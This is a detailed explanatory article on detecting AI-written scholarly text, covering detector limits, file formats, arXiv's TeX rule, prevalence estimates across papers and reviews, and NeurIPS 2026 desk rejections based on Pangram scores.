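| Pangram | PDF, Word, RTF, pasted text | 75 words to 75,000 characters (version 3.1) | Reference lists, dense equations, bullet points, tables of contents, templated writing |
| GPTZero | PDF, Word, images, pasted text | Best on longer texts | Highly procedural text; most accurate on English prose |
| Turnitin | PDF, Word, RTF, plain text | At least 300 words of prose, at most 30,000 words in all | Tables, bullet points, code, annotated bibliographies, poetry |

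Turnitin's length limits exclude most abstracts, which are too short, and many doctoral theses, which are too long. A twenty-page mathematics paper may have little prose between its formulas, so Turnitin's percentage could cover only a small part of it. Pangram needs less text, but it can't locate AI passages more finely than about 75 words, so a human-written sentence or two inside an AI-written page will get the same label as the text around it.

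Formulas and references are harder to handle. Masrour and colleagues advise Pangram's users to remove headers, footers and other formatting before a check. Las Vergnas reports that Pangram's next major version, from October 2026, has stricter limits. Its documentation puts reference sections and AI translations outside the detector's scope, so a venue that leaves references in is going against Pangram's instructions. Pangram's earlier scale would have put the Korean researcher's translated paper under light assistance, but the newer documentation doesn't support any verdict on it.

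GPTZero warns in its FAQ that its detector sometimes flags procedural text as AI-generated and works better on descriptive passages. This could affect many scientists, because methods sections are procedural. In a chemistry paper, for example, they use standard phrases for heating, stirring and filtering. Earlier tests found almost no false flags on abstracts, which don't contain step-by-step procedures.

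Venues may also extract the text themselves. Pangram's *Inference API*, the manual for connecting programs to the detector, describes a bulk service that takes a list of plain texts. A conference that sends thousands of papers this way must first convert its PDFs to text with software it chooses. Files that users upload directly go through an extraction program called PyMuPDF, at least in version 3.1. The same paper could therefore get two different scores from the same detector. Turnitin's *File requirements for an AI writing report* advises teachers to collect all their students' work in one format to keep the processing uniform. A journal that accepts both Word files and PDFs also faces the problem of uneven processing.

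None of the three companies lists TeX among the formats it accepts. An editor could paste a TeX file in as plain text, but the detector would score the commands and comments as if they were prose. It would be better to clean the file first. TeX marks where each formula starts and ends and where the reference list begins, so a short program can remove the formulas and references and pass only the sentences to the detector, in the right order. This may partly explain why *SnapJudge* did better with the LaTeX source of proofs than with text from the PDF.

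### What else a file can contain

An editor can recognize AI use without a detector if a manuscript contains a phrase such as "Certainly, here is a more formal version". Authors occasionally leave such phrases in the visible text, and they can also leave them in parts of the file that never appear on the page. How much of this hidden material a checker gets depends on the file format. In the table, a cloud document is one that the author writes on a provider's website, such as Google Docs. The checker sees its contents only if the author gives access.

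| | PDF | TeX source | Word file | Cloud document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private comments | Rarely | Yes, until someone deletes them | Yes, until someone deletes them | Yes |
| Leftover prompts or chatbot replies | In the text, visible or hidden | Also in comments and unused files | Also in comments and tracked changes | Also in earlier versions |
| References as structured data | Rarely | Usually | If the author used a reference manager | If the author used a reference manager |
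| Tracked changes | No | Not normally | If the author turned tracking on | If the author used suggestions |
| Version history | No | Only if the author includes it | A revision count and editing time | Yes |
| Signed provenance record | Possible but rare | No | Possible but rare | Not normally |

Structured references have separate fields for the author, title and year. A program can look up each reference in a database and list those that don't seem to exist. With a PDF, the program first has to work out where one reference ends and the next begins.

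A Word file records little about how it was written unless the author turned on tracked changes. It normally stores the number of times it was saved and the number of minutes it was open, but these figures can mislead. If an author pastes a finished manuscript into a journal's Word template, the new file may show ten minutes of editing for a year's work.

A signed provenance record logs which programs created and changed a file, and its cryptographic signature lets a reader check whether anyone has altered the log since. Camera makers and software companies developed such records mainly for photographs and video. For a manuscript, the record would cover only what happened inside the program that signed it. It could confirm that Word saved a paragraph on a certain day, but not whether the author composed it in a notebook, in another editor or in a conversation with ChatGPT.

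### Why a source file proves little

An author who supplies a paper's TeX source has not shown that a person wrote the paper, because an LLM writes TeX as readily as English, including the formulas, the section commands and the reference file.

The useful evidence in a source file is the material authors forget to remove, such as comments and unused files. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) searched the source files of public preprints for sensitive information and found links to private documents, along with 47 login credentials and cloud access keys. Authors who leave in passwords will sometimes leave in a chatbot's replies too. The study recommends removing comments and unused files before upload, which is sound advice for protecting passwords and unpublished ideas, so a well-organised, honest author would also submit a clean source file.

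Suppose 5% of the AI-written papers on a preprint server have a chatbot's reply in a comment. Searching the comments finds those papers and misses the other 95%. A hit is good evidence that the authors used an LLM, but a paper with no hit is almost as suspect as before, as with a detector that misses most AI text.

A comment that contains an LLM's version of a paragraph does not prove that anyone broke the rules. The author may have tried that version, disliked it and kept the original. The comment may also come from a co-author, or reflect only polishing that the venue allows. The checker would have to compare the comment with the published paragraph and then with the venue's rules.

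### Version histories

A version history records how a document grew, so it can provide evidence that the finished text lacks. GPTZero recommends it to teachers who have received a positive result from its detector. It considers an essay likely to be authentic if the student typed it in Google Docs, with several edits over a reasonable period. GPTZero also sells a tool that replays the writing process. According to a University of Kentucky guide, some people propose tracking the writing process as a less harmful alternative to detectors, but this has its own limitations and risks. NeurIPS demanded version histories in 2026.

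An edit history records how the words entered the document. Months of false starts, reordered sections and corrections by three co-authors are hard to explain unless people worked on the paper, so such a record would help an accused author. But it doesn't show where each sentence came from, because the history would look much the same if the author had discussed every paragraph with an LLM in another window.

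The absence of a history proves even less. Many researchers write TeX on their own computers in simple editors that keep no history. Some save versions with Git, a program for recording changes to code, but Git records a version only when the user tells it to. Others write a section offline and paste it into a shared document, where it appears all at once, as a passage from a chatbot would. Authors can also create or alter records on their own computers afterwards, so a history kept by an outside provider is stronger evidence than one the author supplies.

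Sharing a history can also expose an author's unpublished results, abandoned ideas and frank remarks about colleagues, and the co-authors who made those remarks may not have agreed to share them.

Las Vergnas, an emeritus professor of education at Paris Nanterre, doubts that any of this tells people what they want to know. In one of his examples, two researchers ask an LLM to write up the same argument and receive identical wording. One had let the LLM construct the argument and accepted it without examination, while the other had developed it in a long, critical exchange with the LLM. No detector could distinguish the two cases, however finely it divided the text, but a record of the conversations could show the difference. Las Vergnas therefore favours documenting the process, and he deposited the main conversation behind his own article in a public archive. But he describes such records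 as necessarily partial, since they don't by themselves prove that the human was in control or that the work is good. He also warns against turning documentation into compulsory surveillance.

### arXiv's demand for the source

Most venues never see a paper's source files, but arXiv receives them for many submissions. It typically rejects PDFs made from TeX, with exceptions case by case, and accepts PDFs from Word and other programs. Luo and Zhang show the message that authors receive when arXiv's software classifies an uploaded PDF as made from TeX. The upload stops until they supply the source, which arXiv uses to build its own PDF.

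arXiv explains the rule in *Why Submit the TeX/LaTeX Source?*, and detecting AI is not among its reasons. The first is conversion. arXiv now makes HTML versions of its papers, mainly for readers with impaired vision, and expects this to help it meet legal requirements on accessibility. HTML also suits people who read on a phone. The conversion needs what arXiv calls contextual information, such as the link between an equation and its label or between a citation and its entry in the reference list. TeX source has these links, and most of them disappear when a program turns the source into a page layout.

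arXiv also wants the source for preservation. PDF wasn't yet in use when arXiv opened in 1991, and arXiv wants to be able to produce papers in whatever format replaces it. It has already added clickable links to old papers by processing their TeX files again. arXiv also argues that researchers can learn from one another's TeX code. The only misconduct the page discusses is plagiarism. Some authors worry that a public source makes copying easier, and arXiv replies that copying from it is also easier to detect. It keeps every version of a paper to help settle disputes over who was first, but these are the versions the author chose to post, so they don't show how the author wrote the first one.

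arXiv's processing even removes some of the evidence that a checker might want. In *TeX Submissions*, arXiv asks authors to leave out unused figures, backup files and referees' letters, and it deletes any hidden files when it announces the paper, because they may be leftovers from version-control systems. Git keeps its history in a hidden folder, which this deletion should remove, but some public arXiv sources contain entire Git repositories all the same. arXiv does insist on one useful item, the processed reference list. It doesn't run BibTeX, the program that builds the list from an author's database, so authors who use BibTeX have to upload the result. arXiv encourages them to include its own paper identifiers in a standard form that software can collect automatically.

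Once arXiv has announced a paper, anyone can download the source and search it. Luo and Zhang mention automated accounts on X that repost comments from TeX files. A journal editor could also read the comments in the source of a manuscript's arXiv version, though the same limits on what they prove would apply.

### Objections to the rule

Some authors can't easily comply with arXiv's TeX requirement because their papers need software that arXiv doesn't run. arXiv compiles plain TeX, LaTeX and pdfLaTeX, but not XeLaTeX or LuaLaTeX, two newer engines that handle modern fonts and non-Latin scripts better. Luo and Zhang also cite arXiv's own accessibility study, in which 25% of respondents named the TeX requirement as a barrier to submitting accessible papers. arXiv, however, defends the requirement partly on grounds of accessibility. Both claims can be true, since the source helps arXiv make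 accessible HTML while the requirement prevents authors from uploading an accessible PDF they have already prepared.

The second complaint concerns private comments. arXiv tells authors who fear embarrassment that "you should probably take them out", and offers a one-line program that does so and a link to a more thorough tool. This is reasonable, but it relies on every co-author knowing that the files will be public and remembering to clean them.

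arXiv's software has also mistaken other programs' PDFs for TeX. In a mailing-list exchange with Dimech (2021), Basile Audoly complained that arXiv was blocking papers written in TeXmacs, a free scientific editor that, despite its name, does its own typesetting. arXiv wanted LaTeX sources that didn't exist, while it accepted PDFs from Word. Dimech suggested exporting the papers to LaTeX and submitting that. Audoly thought arXiv should correct the error once instead of making every TeXmacs user convert every paper. Dimech agreed that it was unfair to accept files from Word and block these.

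Luo and Zhang concluded in 2025 that nobody can reliably tell from a PDF which program made it. They reported their findings to arXiv that October, and arXiv replied two days later that it saw no security risk, that it does "not require TeX source in all situations", and that a human always takes part in moderation. That is a fair answer for a rule about file conversion, where failing to detect a TeX paper leaves arXiv without a good HTML page, but it would be a poor one if arXiv relied on the source to catch AI-written papers, because people with something to hide would have the strongest reason to withhold it.

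According to Luo and Zhang, two other preprint servers, bioRxiv for biology and the Cryptology ePrint Archive, ask only for PDFs, although many cryptographers write in LaTeX. Their moderators can still run a detector on the extracted text, with all the problems of extraction. But they don't get the comments in the LaTeX source, and they have to find the references on the page.

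## Estimates of AI writing across whole collections

Measuring how common AI writing has become requires only an estimate of its share across a collection of papers. This is much easier than judging a single paper, as an editor or moderator must.

Take a collection of 10,000 abstracts and a word that human authors use in 1% of abstracts and an LLM uses in 26%. If the LLM wrote 2,000 of the abstracts, the word will appear in about 520 of those and in about 80 of the 8,000 human ones. That makes 600, or 6% of the collection. As a detector the word is hopeless, because flagging every abstract that contains it would accuse 80 innocent authors and miss 1,480 AI abstracts. But anyone who knows the two rates can work back from the 6% to the share of AI abstracts, usually written α:

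$$\alpha=\frac{0.06-0.01}{0.26-0.01}=0.20$$

Only the total matters here, and chance has little effect on a large total. The 95% margin of error on α is about two percentage points with 10,000 abstracts and about nineteen with 100. With a single abstract, the calculation is meaningless. A larger collection doesn't reduce an error in the 1% or the 26%, though, and many disagreements between published estimates result from differences in how researchers obtained those two numbers.

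### The mixture method

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) extended this reasoning from one word to all adjectives and applied it to peer reviews. They treat a collection as a mixture, $(1-\alpha)P+\alpha Q$, where $P$ is the distribution of human text and $Q$ the distribution of LLM text.

To estimate $P$ they used reviews that people had written before ChatGPT. To estimate $Q$ they gave an LLM the papers and the conference's reviewing instructions and had it write reviews of its own. For each adjective $t$ they then counted the share of sentences containing it in the human pile, $p(t)$, and in the LLM pile, $q(t)$. The probability of a sentence $x$ under human authorship is

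$$P(x)=\prod_{t\in x}p(t)\prod_{t\notin x}\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)$$

and $Q(x)$ has the same form with $q(t)$. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that adjectives appear independently of one another. They don't, but the assumption makes the calculation manageable. For a new collection of $n$ sentences, the estimate is the α that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl((1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\bigr)$$

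With a single word, the method gives the same answer as the calculation above. Liang and colleagues checked it on artificial mixtures with known values of α.

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that LLMs had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. The paper found no significant sign of ChatGPT in reviews for the Nature group's journals.

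*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1.1 million papers. It estimated AI use in 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts on arXiv by September 2024, and in 7.7% in mathematics. The estimates for November 2022, before ChatGPT, were 2.4% and 2.5% respectively. Those early figures are almost certainly error, so the 2024 estimate for mathematics is only about five points above the method's error.

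The weak point of these estimates is $Q$, which researchers have to guess because they don't know which LLMs authors use or what they ask for. Two teams that estimated $Q$ from their own prompts got 18% and 35% for computer science abstracts on arXiv in early 2024. *Beyond Via* (2026) also found that estimates for arXiv depend on the chosen words, LLMs and prompts. It found that the share of text resembling GPT-3.5's style rose and then fell, presumably as authors moved to newer LLMs. A mixture estimate based on an old LLM therefore becomes outdated, much as a trained detector does.

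The baseline for human writing can also be wrong. If engineers in one country have always favoured a word that LLMs also favour, an estimate based on a baseline pooled over all countries will count their habit as AI writing. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by estimating the AI share for each country and field twice, once against a pooled baseline and once against its own. It does the same for papers from 2021, when any AI share must be an error.

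### The excess-word method

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) avoid guessing $Q$ in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They use an approach borrowed from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years.

The invented word can still give a lower bound on LLM use if nobody knows that it appears in 26% of LLM-written abstracts. Its frequency before ChatGPT suggests that it should appear in 1% of all abstracts, but it appears in 6%. If nothing else made the word popular, LLMs must have helped write at least 5% of the abstracts. The true share is 20%, and the method finds only a quarter of it because it can't detect LLM-written abstracts that don't contain the word.

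Kobak and colleagues used 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed to estimate a lower bound on the share written with the help of LLMs in 2024. They drew a straight line through each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. "Delves" was 28 times as common as the line predicted, but it is rare, so it adds little to the bound. The frequency of "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, which alone puts the LLM share at 5.2% or more.

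Combining words raises the lower bound, since an abstract counts if it contains any word in the group. A group of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate group of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. In 2021, four words tied to COVID-19 had exceeded their expected frequency by 6.9 percentage points. Almost all of the pandemic's new vocabulary was about the subject, while nearly all of the 2024 words were stylistic, and most were verbs.

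The lower bound was about 5% for Britain and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Authors in the second group may use LLMs more, but Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may simply be better at noticing and deleting an LLM's odd word choices. In that case, the bound would underestimate native speakers' use by more.

Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, got a similar figure for all fields from a cruder count. He took the fastest yearly growth a group of words had shown before 2023, assumed it would have continued, and counted the papers in excess of that projection. For his strongest group, the surplus was about 12% of 2024 articles. The same count for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which no LLM should favour, gave a surplus of under 1%.

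### From a lower bound to 89%

The newest estimate is far higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the mixture equation for a single word, $f=(1-\alpha)p+\alpha q$, where $f$ is the observed frequency, $p$ the expected human frequency and $q$ the unknown LLM frequency. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1,

$$\alpha\ge\frac{f-p}{1-p}$$

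This raises the bound for the invented word only from 5% to 5.05%, but it helps much more with common words. "These" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against an expected 33%, so the simple gap is 17 percentage points and the new bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. With a large enough group of words, nearly every LLM-edited text will contain at least one, so $q$ is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues tried groups of different sizes, threw out those with unstable results and kept the highest bound as their estimate.

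Across 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, they found signs of LLM help in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025. For 2024 abstracts, their figure was 31%, more than twice the earlier bound.

The method is sensitive to the human word frequency it assumes. For a fixed group of words that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, 83% of papers contained at least one in 2022 and 95% did in 2025. They put the LLM share for 2025 at 68%, which implies that about 84% of papers written without an LLM would contain one. If people have picked up these words from reading LLM prose, and 90% of unaided papers would now contain one, the same formula gives 0.05/0.10, or 50%.

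Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think that human vocabulary changes too slowly to matter much. Their simulation recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but it used known, fixed human word frequencies, so it doesn't test whether changes in vocabulary matter. Surveys offer some independent support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing. An estimate above half for recent biomedical papers seems safe to me, and 89% is plausible but less certain.

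### Words that authors drop

Both methods depend on authors not removing the words that LLMs overuse. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked word frequencies in arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, several widely discussed papers identified "delve", "intricate" and similar words as signs of ChatGPT. Those words began to appear less often in April, while "significant", which had attracted less attention, kept becoming more common.

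The fall more likely happened because authors read the lists and edited their abstracts than because a newer LLM used different words. Other researchers had pointed to GPT-4o, but Geng and Trotta reply that it came out in May 2024, after the decline had begun.

Counting only "delve" would have suggested that AI writing was declining in late 2024, when every broader measure was still rising. Geng and Trotta recommend counting common words, which don't arouse suspicion, and words that LLMs use less than people do. For example, "is" and "are" have become less frequent in arXiv abstracts since ChatGPT was released.

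### A share of what?

The headline figures differ partly because they count different things.

| Collection | Date | Estimate | What the percentage counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews at four AI conferences (Liang and colleagues) | 2023–24 | 6.5% to 16.9% | Text that an LLM wrote or substantially changed |
| Computer science abstracts on arXiv (Liang and colleagues) | September 2024 | 22.5% | Sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially changed |
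| PubMed abstracts (Kobak and colleagues) | 2024 | At least 13.5% | Abstracts with any LLM processing |
| Journal articles in all fields (Gray) | 2024 | About 12% | Articles with more marker words than expected |
| Biomedical abstracts (Holzwarth and colleagues) | December 2025 | 68% | Abstracts with any sign of LLM help |
| Full biomedical papers (Holzwarth and colleagues) | December 2025 | 89% | Papers with any sign of LLM help, in any section |

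The 89% can include papers in which an LLM polished only one paragraph. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length, they estimated LLM help in 68% of Discussion passages and 32% of Methods passages, so much of the text in these papers shows no LLM influence.

None of the figures shows how much text an LLM polished and how much it wrote, because a word like "crucial" looks the same whether the LLM added it while correcting grammar or while writing a new paragraph. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) use the mixture method to score individual papers and note that proofreading raises the estimate only slightly. But the Korean researcher's translated paper and a paper that an LLM wrote from an outline would both raise the total.

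Some indirect evidence suggests that the wording of papers has changed more than the research. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends from before 2023 continued, apart from the frequency of some words. That is consistent with heavy use of LLMs for phrasing, but it doesn't rule out a minority of wholly generated papers, which would barely change the averages.

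### Review papers on arXiv

Shares can also mislead when the groups differ in size. In October 2025 arXiv stopped taking unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a large number of LLM-written ones but giving no figures. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) looked for those figures in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*.

They had an LLM sort arXiv papers into reviews (including position papers) and everything else by title and abstract, then estimated the AI share of each group with both the mixture method and Pangram. On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, Pangram flagged nothing, but the mixture method found 13.1% AI text among reviews and 1.9% among other papers. Review papers evidently always sounded a bit like ChatGPT. Elazar and Antoniak corrected for this with

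$$\alpha_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\alpha_{\text{observed}}-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}}$$

where FPR is the false positive rate from the earlier years. (It is the same formula as Holzwarth and colleagues' bound, and it likewise assumes that the method misses no AI text.) An uncorrected 30% for review papers would become about 19%.

After correction, the mixture method put the 2025 share at 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers, while Pangram flagged 43.3% and 23.3%. arXiv was right that reviews are more often AI-written, but computer scientists post nearly twelve times as many other papers as reviews. Elazar and Antoniak estimate from Pangram's results that 4,783 LLM-generated reviews appeared in 2025, against 26,801 other LLM-generated papers, almost six times as many. These counts imply slightly lower shares than 43.3% and 23.3%, but those percentages would also give a ratio of about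 six. Removing every review would have removed about 15% of the AI-generated papers.

The data contain only papers that arXiv posted. If moderators were already rejecting many AI-written reviews, these made up a larger share of submissions than of posted papers. The label "LLM-generated" is also broad, because it includes papers that Pangram called only "possibly AI" and may cover heavy editing with AI.

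Most of the analysis used abstracts alone. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer science papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them. Many authors apparently use an LLM for the abstract and write the rest themselves.

### One scan, ten fields

Abstracts can also understate AI use. unslop (2026), the developer of a free detector, reports a paper that scored under 20% on its abstract and over 70% on its body. Elazar and Antoniak couldn't have found such a case because they checked full texts only when the abstract was flagged.

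unslop scored the body text of 12,750 arXiv papers, about 25 per month in each of ten fields from January 2023 to July 2026, plus a control group from 2021 and 2022. It set the threshold so that 0.4% of the control papers crossed it, and always used a paper's first version, so that a later revision couldn't put 2026 prose into a 2023 paper. The flagged share was about 32% in the latest full quarter. Over the last twelve months it was 65.0% in computer science, 34.0% in applied physics, 10.7% in astrophysics and 0.7% in mathematics.

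Mathematicians may well use LLMs less for writing, but hardly ninety times less. unslop itself warns that the detector learned from ordinary scientific English, and that a mathematics paper without its formulas is a thin, unusual sort of prose. If the detector caught 85% of AI-written mathematics, as it does of AI-written academic text in general, then 0.7% flagged would mean that under 1% of the papers are AI-written. If it caught only 5%, the same 0.7% would mean 14%. The scan can't distinguish these cases. Other estimates put the gap between the two fields anywhere from threefold to almost thirtyfold:

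| Estimate | Computer science | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues, mixture method on abstracts, September 2024 | 22.5% | 7.7% |
| Elazar and Antoniak, mixture method on abstracts, 2025 | About 20% | About 0.7% |
| Elazar and Antoniak, Pangram on abstracts, 2025 | About 21% | About 3% |
| unslop, own detector on body text, year to July 2026 | 65.0% | 0.7% |

Even the two mixture estimates for mathematics differ by a factor of ten.

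The overall figure also depends on the mix of fields. unslop sampled each field about equally, but arXiv received roughly 154,000 computer science papers and 58,000 mathematics papers in 2025, by Elazar and Antoniak's count. For those two fields, the plain average of unslop's rates is 33%, and the average weighted by number of papers is 47%. The figure of "about a third of new papers" therefore applies to an evenly mixed sample, not to what arXiv receives.

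### The ICLR 2026 reviews

In late 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that an LLM had written some of the reviews of a paper he had submitted to ICLR 2026. He asked for help on social media, and Pangram offered to scan all of the conference's papers and reviews. There were 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

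Pangram labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. The company sells the detector and so had an interest in a striking result, but it also ran a control on reviews from ICLR 2022. Outside researchers measured low false positive rates for the detector, which makes it unlikely that most of the 21% were written without AI.

It is less clear what "fully AI-generated" covers. In Saha and colleagues' test, an earlier version of Pangram usually applied its AI label even when an LLM had only expanded a human reviewer's own points. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore come from people who read the paper, noted its faults and had an LLM write the prose. The scan doesn't show how many reviews were written this way rather than generated from the PDF and submitted unedited.

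*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the mixture method to individual documents from earlier rounds of ICLR. In the latest round it covered, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers had an estimated AI share above 15%. Classifying documents one at a time loses the averaging that makes the method reliable, and the LLM reference text came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The results still match Pangram's finding that reviewers relied on LLMs for their prose much more than authors did. Pangram found that 61% of the ICLR 2026 papers were mostly human-written and 9% were more than half AI-generated. ICLR had rejected and removed some fully AI-generated papers before the scan, so the share of mostly AI-generated papers among all submissions was somewhat higher.

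ICLR's organisers responded that anyone who used an LLM had to disclose it and was responsible for its output. To enforce that, they would have to judge the 15,899 reviews one by one.

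## A conference that rejected papers on detector scores

ICLR's organisers had a detector score for every review and a rule to enforce. A few months later, the chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track were in a similar position with submissions, and they acted mostly on the scores. In June 2026 they rejected 178 papers without review and required proof that another 123 had followed the track's rule on AI. Together these made up 31% of about 970 submissions. The chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, described their thresholds and tests on the conference's blog.

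### What authors knew when they submitted

NeurIPS published the rule, which limited AI in the text to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", in its call for position papers, before the deadline of 6 May. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule, and the call warned that violators risked desk rejection of anything they had submitted to the track. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI. (NeurIPS checked on reviewers by a different method, hidden instructions in the papers, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.)

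The conference's main programme was much more relaxed. According to *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), authors there didn't have to document spell checking, grammar suggestions or editing help, and had to describe their use of an LLM only if it was an important or unusual part of their method. The same paper, with the same Pangram score, could therefore be acceptable in the NeurIPS main programme, need a declaration at ICLR and break the position track's rule. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* points out that a detector can even rate a permitted use as more suspicious than a forbidden one.

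The conference did not mention a detector, a threshold or a requirement to keep drafts in its call for papers. Authors learned of all three in June, when their papers were already finished.

### The first scan

The chairs first ran the submissions through Pangram 3.3.2 with its default windows. According to NeurIPS, 273 of 969 papers scored 100%, meaning every window exceeded the 0.75 threshold.

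This surprised the chairs, who had read audits putting Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, so they scanned papers from other venues for comparison, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. FAccT papers resemble position papers in style, and those from 2022 predate ChatGPT, so any flag on them would have been a mistake. The chairs also scanned samples from another NeurIPS track, on datasets and evaluations.

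| Collection | Papers | Scoring 50% or more | Scoring 90% or more | Scoring 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
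| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The FAccT rows are the best evidence that the scan wasn't simply detecting the way people argue in position papers. If it were, the 2022 papers should have scored high too. The 2025 row is also evidence against the idea that researchers in that field had by then absorbed so much LLM style that their unaided prose looked artificial.

FAccT is still an imperfect control. Its papers had passed peer review and revision, whereas the NeurIPS papers were new submissions. The FAccT sample was also small. Zero flags in 159 papers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true flag rate of up to about 1.9%.

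The chairs also cited a finding that only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 were AI-generated. Pangram scanned the conference's submissions and classified 9% of them as more than half AI-generated. The position track's 70.5% is far above that, though the ICLR scan used different scoring.

### Smaller windows

With default windows, a score of 100% can overstate how much of a paper an LLM wrote. For example, a paper might repeat a pattern of one paragraph by the author and two by ChatGPT, each about 100 words long. Every 300-word window would then contain about 200 words of AI text, so Pangram may flag every window and give the paper 100%. With 100-word windows that line up with the paragraphs, the score would be about 67%.

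The chairs tried windows of about 100 and about 50 words for this reason. But short windows give a detector less text to judge, so they first had ChatGPT write ten position papers and checked how many Pangram still detected.

| Window size | Average score of the ten papers | Scoring 50% or more | Scoring 70% or more | Scoring 90% or more | Scoring 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
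| About 100 words | 91% | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 250 to 350 words (default) | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The poor result with 50-word windows isn't surprising, because an earlier version of Pangram had a 75-word minimum. The chairs chose 100-word windows. Among the real submissions, the share scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. The share scoring at least 50% fell less, from 70.5% to 62.3%.

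The fall to 12.7% has two causes. Some papers drop because the finer windows separate out passages that a person wrote, and others drop only because Pangram is less accurate on 100 words than on 300. The ten ChatGPT papers give a rough idea of the second effect, since three of them fell below 90% although they contained no human writing. If all the high-scoring submissions had behaved like those ten, about 30% of submissions would have stayed above 90%. The actual figure was less than half that, so many of the papers probably contained a good deal of human writing, or AI text that a person had reworked. This comparison relies on a very small sample, all of it from ChatGPT.

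The change protected authors who had mixed their own writing with an LLM's. It also meant that about three in ten unedited ChatGPT papers would probably fall below the 90% mark.

### Permitted and forbidden uses

Whether a high score shows a breach of the rule depends on how Pangram scores permitted uses. To find out, the chairs took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 process the passages in each of the dozen or so ways on their list of permitted and forbidden uses. One of the more elaborate set-ups alternated two rounds of AI edits with two rounds of human edits.

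Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permitted ones, even where the LLM had changed the wording a lot. In another trial, the chairs cut each passage short and had the LLM complete it, with the AI part ranging from 5% to 95% of the text. Pangram never flagged a passage that was 20% AI-written or less.

Zero flags in ten passages is compatible with a true flag rate as high as 26% for any one use. The kind of instruction given to the LLM also matters. In Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts after an LLM had improved their prose, and an author who asked for the same help might sincerely call it copy-editing. The chairs admit that the terms of their rule "are inherently ambiguous".

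The completion trial is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it shows that a flagged window is probably more than one-fifth AI text, not that it is mostly AI text.

A 6,000-word paper has about sixty windows of 100 words, and about 48 of them had to exceed 0.75 for the paper to score 80%. Scattered errors would hardly ever produce that score, so the main risk was to authors whose style or editing method causes Pangram to misclassify text throughout a paper.

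### Who lost their paper

The chairs combined the scores with what they knew about the authors.

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected, no appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected, no appeal | 80% or more | An author had several solo-authored submissions, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 |
| Rejected, no appeal | 50% or more | The authors had declared no AI use, or had made no declaration | 22 |
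| Rejected unless the authors proved compliance | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

About 123 papers scored 90% or more with 100-word windows, but only 77 appear in the top row. (The number of requests for proof was also 77, apparently by coincidence.) The other 46 or so presumably also met one of the further conditions, and the chairs counted them there. If so, roughly 55 of the 178 rejected papers scored below 90%, and their authors lost the chance to appeal because of the further conditions.

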